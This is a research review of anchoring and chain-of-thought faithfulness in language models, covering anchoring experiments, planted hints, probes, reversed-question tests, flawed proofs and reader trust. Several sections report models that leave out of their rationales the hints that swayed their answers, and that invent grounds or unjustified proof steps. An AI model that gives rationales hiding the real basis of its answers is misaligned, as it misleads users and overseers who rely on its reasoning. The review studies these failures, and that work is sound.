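In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people gave higher estimates of the percentage of African countries in the United Nations after seeing the number 65 than after seeing 10. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, repeated this with six small, older models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. Valencia-Clavijo told each model that a roulette wheel had landed on 10 or 65, asked whether the true percentage was larger or smaller than that, and then asked for a best guess. Because the original experiment may have been in the models' training data, the main results use other questions and partly other pairs of numbers. Most answers shifted towards the anchor, but the size of the shift varied widely between models.

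Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 100 questions. In 60 of them, the model first states whether the answer is higher or lower than a given number, then makes its own estimate. For these questions they use the anchoring index, a standard measure in psychology:

index = |median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|

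One question is how many fjords Norway has, with 2,500 as the high anchor. Suppose the low anchor is 500, and the median estimates are 1,900 after the high anchor and 1,100 after the low one. The estimates differ by 800 and the anchors by 2,000, so the index is 800 / 2,000 = 0.4. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and 1 means that the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6.

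The other 40 questions each follow an irrelevant sentence, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. The measure for these questions is the average relative change from the answer given without the sentence. A question counts as anchored if the difference is statistically significant and exceeds 0.4 for the index or 0.2 for the relative change.

| Model | Anchoring index | Anchored questions, both types |
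|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.278 | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.321 | 22.0% |

Both measures count a shift away from the anchor the same as a shift towards it. Random variation between runs also inflates the average relative change. The percentages therefore show how often a number in the prompt changes the answer, which is somewhat broader than anchoring.

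### How the number acts inside the model

Huang, Bie and colleagues also looked for the effect inside Llama-3.1-8B. They swapped activations between different runs of the same ten questions to see which activations affected the answer. Those at the anchor and at the words "higher" and "lower" affected it only before the middle layers.

Owusu and colleagues traced the effect through the connections between parts of the network, in two Qwen2.5 and two Llama-3.1 models. They reused the slot-machine prompts, the control prompts and the measure m (the correct option's logit minus the anchor option's) from their behavioural test. They ran the control prompt but kept its activations only along a selected set of connections, and replaced all others with activations from the anchored prompt. The share of the difference that the selected connections recover is

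f = (m with selected connections − m anchored) / (m control − m anchored)

If m is 3 in the control run, 1 in the anchored run and 2.8 with the selected connections, f is 0.9. The top-ranked 5% of connections recovered 92% of the effect of a low number in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, but only 41% in the instruction-tuned Llama model.

Low and high numbers acted through much the same pathways. About two-thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and connections selected for one direction worked almost as well for the other. These connections were concentrated in earlier layers in Llama, in line with Huang, Bie and colleagues, but in the middle and later layers in Qwen. Instruction tuning changed which connections mattered most. When Owusu and colleagues used the tuned Qwen model's top 5% in the base model, the share recovered for low numbers fell from 92% to 29%.

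The number affected these models even though they wrote no reasoning, so a model that writes a chain of thought may already favour an anchored answer when it begins. Earlier work that Owusu and colleagues cite found that models could resist an anchor when they were confident and remained susceptible when they were unsure, whether or not they were accurate.

### Whether reasoning weakens the effect

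Many psychologists attribute anchoring to fast, intuitive judgement, which slower thinking can correct. If written reasoning works similarly, it should reduce anchoring in models. But in an early test, *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) gave 62 forecasting questions with high or low hints to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and concluded that chain-of-thought prompting was not enough to remove the effect.

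The two reasoning models in the table above have the lowest rates of anchoring, but this is weak evidence that reasoning is the cause. DeepSeek-R1 anchors on only two or three fewer questions in a hundred than GPT-4o, and the two models differ in many other ways. A better comparison pairs a reasoning model with a closely related model that answers without long reasoning.

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, came closer to this in a simulation of price negotiations. One model plays the seller and another the buyer of an item from a set of online advertisements. In the anchored condition, the seller's instructions are to open with a price above its target. Each condition has 322 negotiations over 161 items. The buyer's result at an agreed price p is

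u = (p_max − p) / (p_max − p_target)

where p_target is the buyer's target price and p_max is a limit set 70% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. The models never see this limit. Susceptibility to the anchor is the average fall in u when the seller opens high.

In one example, the seller of an apartment has a target of $2,550 and the buyer a target of $1,530, so p_max is $2,244. In the ordinary negotiation they agree on $2,150, and u is 0.13. When the seller opens at $2,750, they agree on $2,450, and u is −0.29. The fall is 0.42, close to the averages for most of the models:

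| Buyer | Fall in u | Fall in u when told of the seller's tactic |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring, but the evidence is mixed when the buyer receives no warning. QwQ, which is based on Qwen2.5, was clearly less susceptible than Qwen2.5, but o1 was no less susceptible than GPT-4o. Both reasoning models benefited much more clearly when the prompt warned them. They also got better prices than their counterparts in every condition, including the one without an anchor, so reasoning seems to have made them tougher negotiators whether or not it reduced anchoring.

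In 32 of 50 negotiations that the researchers read, GPT-4o gave higher satisfaction ratings as a buyer when the seller opened high, even though it agreed to higher prices. The researchers suggest that a large discount from an inflated price looks like a success.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models from four families on 30 management scenarios, five of which concern anchoring. The model answers on a scale of 7 or 11 points, with and without an irrelevant number in the prompt, ten times each. The score is

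s = (mean answer with anchor − mean answer without it) / (number of points − 1)

with the sign adjusted so that a positive score means a shift in the direction seen in people. On an 11-point scale, a shift from 4.0 to 5.6 gives 0.16, which is about the average that Kraishan found. Every model had a positive score, from 0.11 for Qwen3's thinking version to 0.20 for Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking.

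Kraishan also requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens. Anchoring did not reliably fall with more thinking, but the higher limits barely increased how much the models thought. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit, and Claude's average rose only from 437 to 620. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit and used similar amounts at all three. The most useful comparison is therefore between no thinking and some thinking in Claude and GPT-5.1. An instruction to restate the anchor lowered the score in all five scenarios, but the average drop was only 0.015 and just short of statistical significance (p = .057).

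The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions. Both found substantial anchoring in reasoning models, and o1's result without a warning fits Kraishan's finding. The main exception is QwQ, whose susceptibility was about a third lower than Qwen2.5's. A reduction of that size would lower Kraishan's average score from 0.16 to about 0.10, and Kraishan's five scenarios may be too few to detect it. Takenami and colleagues had 161 items and could detect smaller differences.

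The tasks also differ. A buyer can compare each offer with a target price and reason again at every turn, but a model estimating an unfamiliar quantity may have nothing to check the anchor against, however long it reasons. Neither study tests what happens when a model thinks ten times longer about the same estimate.

### Suggested answers that the reasoning doesn't mention

A suggested answer can affect a chain of thought more directly than a number, because the model can argue for it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions from 13 difficult reasoning tasks. They either reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)" or added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. When these cues pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy with a chain of thought fell by up to 36 percentage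 points. The models often wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answer, and only one of the 426 such explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the cue.

The fall in accuracy comes from comparing chains of thought with and without the cue, so it measures the harm done by the cue, not by the reasoning. In the experiment, the cue often misled the models even though they reasoned step by step, and their written reasoning hid the source of the error from the reader.

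In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hints and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a much higher figure. In 10,506 cases where a misleading hint influenced an open-weight reasoning model, the thinking text mentioned the hint 87.9% of the time, but the answer shown to the user mentioned it only 32.9% of the time. In more than half of the cases, someone who read only the answer would have missed a hint that appeared in the thinking text. Part of the difference from Chen and colleagues' results may come from counting mentions with a keyword search, which picks up any reference to the hint, even if the model never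 acknowledges relying on it.

In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash mentioned hints far more often when the hints contained equations than when they gave only an answer. Gemini mentioned them more often than GPT-4o. A model probably has to write down part of an equation to use it, but it can adopt a bare answer without comment.

### How a hint changes the reasoning

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, study what they call motivated reasoning, in which a model justifies a hinted answer that it would not otherwise have given. They tested Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with a hint towards each option. They sort the hinted responses into three main groups:

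- Motivated: the model switches from another answer to the hinted one.
- Resistant: the model keeps its original answer, although the hint points elsewhere.
- Aligned: the model gives the hinted answer, as it did without the hint.

Few answers switched to options that the hint did not favour, which suggests that the hint's content caused most of the switches. Some switches might still have had nothing to do with that content, because any change to a prompt can change a close decision.

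The models followed hints least often on AquA, the set of algebra problems, and much more often on CommonsenseQA. A hint may have more effect where the model can't easily check an answer by calculation. Gemma, the smallest model, switched to the hinted answer most often.

Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained probes on responses whose reasoning did not mention the hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, a probe could partly predict whether the model would switch to the hinted answer, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. Such early probes separated motivated from aligned responses about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the whole chain of thought. Probes on activations from the end of the chain did better than GPT-5 nano.

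These predictions fit the idea that the model settles on the hinted answer early, but they don't establish it. A probe could tell motivated from aligned responses just by detecting whether the hint matches the answer the model already favours. It could also detect that the model is unsure, which would make a switch more likely even if it hasn't yet settled on the hinted answer. The researchers leave open which features their probes use.

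A hint can change the content of a model's reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives examples of reasoning before and after a hint was added. In one, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear, which made the hinted option look right. In another, it skipped options such as glaciers and grasslands that it had considered without the hint. Other chains of thought contained false statements.

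Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether reasoning of this kind affects the answer by itself. They used a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, and hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they chose one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint.

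They then removed the hint from the prompt, inserted the first few sentences of that chain and had the model finish it 100 times, repeating this for every sentence in the chain. The more of the chain they inserted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence, and the model did not immediately reject the biased reasoning. The rationales helped produce the answer, even though they did not mention the hint.

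The experiment is limited because the researchers selected chains that ended in the wrong answer. Any chain that supports a wrong answer might push the model towards it, even one written without a hint. The researchers could have inserted unhinted chains that reached the same wrong answer to isolate the hint's effect. Their full set of chains gives more direct evidence that the hint altered the reasoning. The word "Wait", which often marks a reconsideration, appeared 30% less often when the model received a hint.

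### When following a hint is reasonable

A change of answer after a hint is not necessarily a mistake, since a hint can be real evidence. How far it should move the answer depends on how reliable it is and how confident the model already was. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an option X after a hint towards B is proportional to

P(X) × P(hint towards B | X is right)

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 50%, B 30%, and C and D 10% each. An expert who is right 70% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, recommends B. Multiplying each option's probability by the chance that the expert would recommend B if that option were correct gives 0.05 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.01 each for C and D. Dividing by their sum gives B a probability of 75%, so the model should switch to B. If it had started with 96% on A, 2% on B and 1% each on C and D, A would still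 have a probability of about 86%, and the model should keep its answer.

A model can therefore reasonably resist hints on algebra problems it has solved and follow them on common-sense questions where it is unsure. The hints in Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment carried no information, because the researchers pointed to every option in turn, but the model could not detect this from a single prompt. A switch in a single case does not show that the model gave the hint too much weight.

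The hints that worked best were ones a model had less reason to treat as evidence. The least effective was a tag in the prompt marking one option as correct, which a model might reasonably treat as a leaked answer key. An expert's suggestion worked better. The most effective was an answer inserted as if the model had already given it, followed by a request to explain its reasoning. A model's own earlier answer, with no argument behind it, should add little to what the model can work out for itself. This ranking suggests that the models were partly justifying an answer already in the text. They may also have treated the tag as less reliable than a person would, and they may have interpreted the request for an explanation as an instruction to defend the answer.

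Numbers in a prompt also range from worthless to informative. A slot-machine result provides no evidence about the weight of a pelican, but a seller's opening price may be evidence of the lowest price the seller will accept. In one question, Lou and Sun asked for a forecast of Tesla's share price and supplied the price at the same time a week earlier, $334.34, along with that day's low of $326.00 or high of $343.55. Recent prices are relevant, so some movement towards them is sensible. Even if researchers don't know how much movement is justified, they can test whether a model weighs the hint as evidence by varying the stated reliability of the source. A model that does so should follow an expert more readily than a random guess.

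Even when following a hint is sensible, a rationale that leaves it out is misleading. Readers who aren't told that the answer came from a professor's opinion won't know to ask how reliable the professor is, and they may mistake the rationale for a second, independent reason to believe the answer.

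## Rationales that do not support or did not produce the answer

A rationale can fail to support an answer, fail to produce it, or both, and evidence on one fault does not settle the other.

### Four combinations

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave a model an algebra question about a fictional people, the Huhulians. The model had to work out what percentage of Huhulians own at least four TVs, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20% and let it continue. It arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and wrote that the answer was therefore 4.67%.

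The altered step led to a different answer, which suggests that the model relied on its reasoning both times, although one pair of samples can't prove it. Only the original reasoning supports its answer. In the altered version, nothing leads from 6% to 4.67%, and 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked which of four conditions is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model wrote that all four were symptoms, including a slow heartbeat, then contradicted this rationale by correctly answering "slow heartbeat". It had given the same answer without reasoning, so it evidently didn't need the rationale.

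| | The answer depended on the reasoning | The answer did not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning supports the answer** | 24% of 30% is 7.2%, so the answer is 7.2% | A sound explanation of an easy science question that the model answers the same way without it |
| **Reasoning does not support it** | 20% of 30% is 6%, so the answer is 4.67% | All four are symptoms, so a slow heartbeat is the one that isn't |

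Only the rationale in the top left is free of both defects. The columns are less distinct than they look in the table, because an answer can depend partly on its rationale. Even in the anaphylaxis case, the contradictory reasoning raised the model's probability for its answer by about ten percentage points.

### The same answer to opposite questions

Experiments with planted hints show that models can leave out of their rationales what influenced their answers, but the researchers supplied that influence. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same failure in plainly worded questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that compare two things, such as the lengths of two films or the positions of two towns. The questions in a pair differ only in the order of the two things, so the right answer to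 one is yes and to the other is no.

One pair concerns the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 runs. In the paper's printed example, it reasoned correctly that a place in the Northern Hemisphere cannot be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200 runs, although the correct answer is yes. Here it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

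The researchers collected ten responses to each question and counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points across all questions of that type, such as those about film lengths. The model also had to do worse on the question whose right answer went against that lean.

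| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (no instruction tuning) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.37% |
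| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% |

Arcuschin and colleagues call these cases "real, though rare" and stress that most chains of thought remain faithful. The rates are also specific to this test. They chose fairly obscure people, places and works to make the questions hard, which probably raised the rates. Their strict criteria lowered them.

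Ambiguous questions are a particular problem for the lowest figures. Tighter filtering had already lowered the range from the 3.2–19.6% reported in earlier versions of the study. One of the researchers checked a sample of the final questions and found that about 2% of pairs still looked ambiguous. That is too few to explain GPT-4o-mini's result, but it would be about 97 pairs across the full set, and DeepSeek-R1 had only about 18 unfaithful pairs. Requiring a yes or no answer also raised the rates. When the models could answer "N/A", ChatGPT-4o's rate fell from 0.49% to 0.06%, though GPT-4o-mini's fell only to 12.81%.

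Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lowest rate is partly due to its declining to answer. With the small thinking budget, it declined at least once in ten attempts on 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% with the large budget. In longer chains of thought, the model sometimes invented grounds for an answer where it had acknowledged a lack of information in shorter ones.

A model may also answer inconsistently because the order of the names affects which facts it recalls. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the researchers found inconsistencies only in the facts, such as two release dates for the same film. But different recall cannot explain the median of 18% of pairs per model in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, as with the river and the salt flat. The researchers also trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations from before the reasoning. The best probe explained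 about two-thirds of the variation in how often the model said yes to different types of question, including types absent from the probe's training data.

The written arguments may still have helped produce the answers, if the model's lean toward an answer determined which facts it wrote down. Even then, a reader would not learn why the model included those facts.

### Unjustified steps in mathematical proofs

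Arcuschin and colleagues also examined solutions to problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students. They used 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess, and considered only solutions with the right final answer. A language model flagged solutions with steps that were clearly illogical, mattered to the argument and were not acknowledged in the solution, and the researchers then reviewed these solutions by hand.

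One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, found that n = 1 works. For n = 2 it tried only one set of numbers, which failed. It then wrote that, after "careful examination", there were no solutions for any n ≥ 2. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the model had not proved that larger values of n have no solutions.

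The researchers compared a reasoning and a non-reasoning model from each of Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In every pair, the reasoning model took such shortcuts less often, and the overall gap was 17.1 percentage points. The shortcuts also tended to recur on the same problems. When the researchers generated new solutions to problems with a confirmed shortcut, 65% contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. Spurious rationales are therefore rarer on the comparison questions than on hard mathematics.

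When shown these steps in a new session, the strongest models classified them as illogical. The researchers take this as a sign that the models were aware of the errors. But a model may recognise a gap when prompted to check a step without having detected it while writing the proof. The finding establishes that the rationales did not support the answers, but what produced the answers remains unknown. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain all of them, because shortcuts also appeared on the 2024 exam, which took place after the models' training data ended.

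### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the reasoning

Researchers have to change a model's reasoning to find out whether its answer depends on that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues introduced several ways to do this in 2023, using a 175-billion-parameter chat model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's chains of thought averaged four sentences.

"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" uses a truncation test and a corruption test. The truncation test cuts each chain after every sentence, asks the model for an answer, and compares it with the answer after the full chain. In the corruption test, another model rewrites one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continues from there. The paper summarises each test by the area over a curve that plots the share of answers that stay the same against the position of the cut or mistake. If 60% of answers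 stayed the same at every position, the area would be 0.40, and if no answers changed, it would be 0.

| Question set | Truncation | Corruption | Accuracy without → with reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% → 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% → 43% |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% → 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% → 66% |
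| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% → 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% → 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% → 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% → 96% |

The reasoning changed the answer in more than 60% of cases on AQuA and in fewer than 10% on the three science datasets. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so it must have introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected.

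Larger models depended less on their written reasoning, since a model that can already answer a question needs it less. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, answers also changed less in larger models and on easier sums.

The paraphrasing test examined whether chain-of-thought helps because the model's choice of words encodes hidden information. Another model reworded the beginning of each chain without access to the question, and the original model then completed the chain. Accuracy hardly changed, so the exact wording was probably not the source of the benefit.

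An unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored its reasoning, because the model wrote the rest of the chain itself after a planted mistake and could have corrected the error. Some planted sentences were also not real mistakes, since the method produced a plausible mistake only about 80% of the time or a little more. If the answer changed, the text affected it, but the reasoning steps may not have. Lanham and colleagues mention that their model almost always stated its answer in the last steps, so cutting off the end of a chain also removed the answer.

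### Chains that end by stating the answer

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, argues that corruption tests have a serious flaw. Garcia gave models ready-made solutions to GSM8K word problems, each ending with a line such as "The answer is 24", and corrupted the first, middle or last third. With Qwen2.5-3B, corrupting the last third, which contains the answer line, reduced accuracy from 0.97 to 0.21. Corrupting either of the other thirds did not reduce accuracy. Someone using this test would conclude that the last steps matter most.

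Garcia then replaced only the answer line with a filler phrase and repeated the test. This time, corrupting the last third reduced accuracy from 0.96 to 0.92. The model could work out nearly all the answers from the remaining steps, so the large effect in the original test came mostly from the answer line.

A further experiment combined right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong answer lines. The table gives the share of correct answers.

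| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 98.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

The answer line mattered far more than the reasoning, but the reasoning still had an effect. When the answer line was wrong, sound reasoning raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 2% to 40%.

A larger test gave models correct reasoning with a wrong answer in the final line. Qwen2.5-3B repeated the wrong answer 63% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 100% and Qwen2.5-32B only 1%. These figures exaggerate the effect of size, because the 3B and 7B models received a more forceful version of the wrong line. When the models all received the same version, the rate fell from 59% at 7B to 6% at 14B and 1% at 32B. Size was not the only factor, since Qwen3-14B, from a newer generation, followed the wrong line 48% of the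 time. The 32B result comes from one model and 100 problems, and Garcia tested nothing larger.

When Garcia moved the wrong answer from the end of the solution to a heading above the question, Qwen2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time. Qwen2.5-3B followed a wrong last line 69% of the time even when it had written the reasoning itself instead of being given a solution, and 76% of the time on common-sense questions with answers in words instead of numbers.

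When the steps of a solution lead to one number and its last line gives another, a model that follows the last line is clearly anchored on it. The cause may simply be that a model given a finished solution treats the task as reporting the stated answer. Garcia leaves open whether the behaviour comes from following instructions, completing a familiar format or giving more weight to recent text. Instruction tuning cannot be the main cause, since a version of Qwen2.5-7B without it followed the wrong line 90% of the time.

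Reading a finished solution also differs from writing one. Garcia had Qwen2.5-3B solve 200 GSM8K problems and stopped it after each step to ask for an answer. It was right 1.5% of the time before any reasoning, 2% after one step, 14% after two and 56% at the end. Garcia divided the accuracy after one step by the final accuracy to get an early-commitment rate, which was 3.5% for this model and 4.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. So on grade-school mathematics, these models reached their right answers through the written steps. But the rate counts only right answers, so it would not rise if a model settled on a wrong answer after one step and kept it.

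Garcia presents the format test as a re-analysis of Lanham and colleagues' method, but GSM8K was not among their eight question sets, and their model wrote a new ending after each planted mistake, while Garcia's models received a fixed text. The flaw also can't easily explain Lanham and colleagues' main finding. If their model stated its answer at the end of nearly every chain, the missing line should have affected all eight sets, yet truncation changed far more answers on algebra than on school science. Garcia's results are a stronger objection to claims about which step of a chain matters most.

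### Invalid worked examples

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the worked examples in a prompt so that their reasoning no longer led to the answer. Their result might seem to show that valid reasoning is unnecessary. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid version adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version calculates that the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

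With these invalid examples, text-davinci-002 solved 39.5% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 48.5% with valid examples and 15.4% with direct answering. The invalid examples therefore preserved over 80% of the accuracy and 73% of the improvement over direct answering (24.1 of 33.1 points). On Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining several facts, they preserved 87% of the score and 76% of the improvement.

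The invalid reasoning was in the prompt's examples. The experiment shows that these examples did little to teach the model how to calculate, which it had already learned in training. It does not show that a model can reason badly and still answer well, because when the model reached a right answer, its own steps were almost always valid. But when neither the numbers nor the wording of the examples related to the question, accuracy fell to 11.0%, below direct answering.

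Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh suggest in *What makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?* (2023) that worked examples mainly show the model what the task is. Wrong equations did little harm in mathematical examples, where the task remained obvious. Wrong facts did more harm in examples about whether a sentence on sports was plausible, because they obscured the task.

Mistakes in the examples also matter more when the method is unfamiliar. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, inserted false steps into otherwise correct examples. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 46.4% to an average of 13.1% on addition in base 9, which uses the digits 0 to 8, but only from 45.7% to 32.8% on questions about family relationships. A model that has not mastered base 9 has to learn the method from the examples, so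 it copies their mistakes too.

### Confidence in wrong answers

A rationale could also make a model more confident in a wrong answer. Fu and colleagues tested this in seven non-reasoning models on MMLU's more than 15,000 questions. They defined confidence as the probability a model assigned to the option it chose. All seven models were more confident when they reasoned first, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. On subjects such as history and moral disputes, reasoning had little effect on accuracy or lowered it, but considerably increased confidence in wrong answers.

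The difference between right and wrong answers arises partly because the models started out less confident in their wrong answers, so their confidence had more room to rise. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, provides stronger evidence. The researchers grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For example, if a model is right 70% of the time when it is 90% confident, the gap is 0.20. With reasoning, the average gap grew from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B, but shrank from 0.13 to 0.11 for GPT-4o because its accuracy also rose. On questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, accuracy could not change, but the gap still grew in all seven models (from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o) because they became more confident.

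The models may still have been uncertain overall despite this increase, because Fu and colleagues measured the probability of the answer after one particular chain. A model can be nearly certain at the end of each chain while its answers vary from run to run. The high probability is still misleading to a user who sees only one response.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. The experimenters asked a model to reason and answer repeatedly, with all its earlier responses still in the text. After one round, the probability it gave its answer rose almost to 1, but its accuracy did not improve. On one set of questions, confidence also tended to be higher when the reasoning mentioned the chosen answer more often, even when that answer was wrong.

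*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, found that reasoning models were better calibrated than non-reasoning models. It compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets, and the reasoning models did better in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Their calibration also improved as the chain of thought went on, unlike that of the other models. The researchers attribute this to exploring alternatives and backtracking, and non-reasoning models became better calibrated when prompts guided them to do the same. One-sided reasoning therefore seems more likely to inflate confidence than reasoning that considers other answers. The two studies are not directly comparable, though, because this one measured the confidence that models express, not the probability of an answer letter.

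### Effects on readers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether rationales persuade people. They recruited high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. Each person judged four right and four wrong answers and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Each of five groups of 25 people received a different kind of explanation. The shares of wrong answers accepted, given below, are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

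| What readers received with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade readers whether or not the answer is right. Their figures do not support this for the full reasoning, which made readers much more willing to accept right answers and barely changed how often they accepted wrong ones. Readers' judgements therefore improved. A one-sided explanation written after the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by five points, but this could be chance, since each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers.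 Arguments on both sides had the most favourable effect on readers' judgements of wrong answers.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers to factual questions, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies.

Readers can thus treat a visible contradiction as a warning. This fits Arcuschin and colleagues' advice to use chains of thought to discount unreliable answers but not to certify good ones. A coherent rationale that did not help produce the answer gives no such warning. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one explanation at a time trusted unfaithful explanations as much as genuine ones.

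## Mathematical and verbal tasks compared

Chain-of-thought prompting improves accuracy much more on mathematical tasks than on verbal ones. Anchoring could be part of the reason, since a model can more easily produce a rationale for the answer it was already likely to give on a verbal task. But reasoning may also help less on verbal tasks because they involve little calculation.

### The size of the difference

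Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering, with 1,218 comparisons in total. On average, chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, by 12.3 on mathematics and by 6.9 on logical reasoning. Across these three categories, the average score rose from 45.5 to 56.9. Across the other categories combined, it rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

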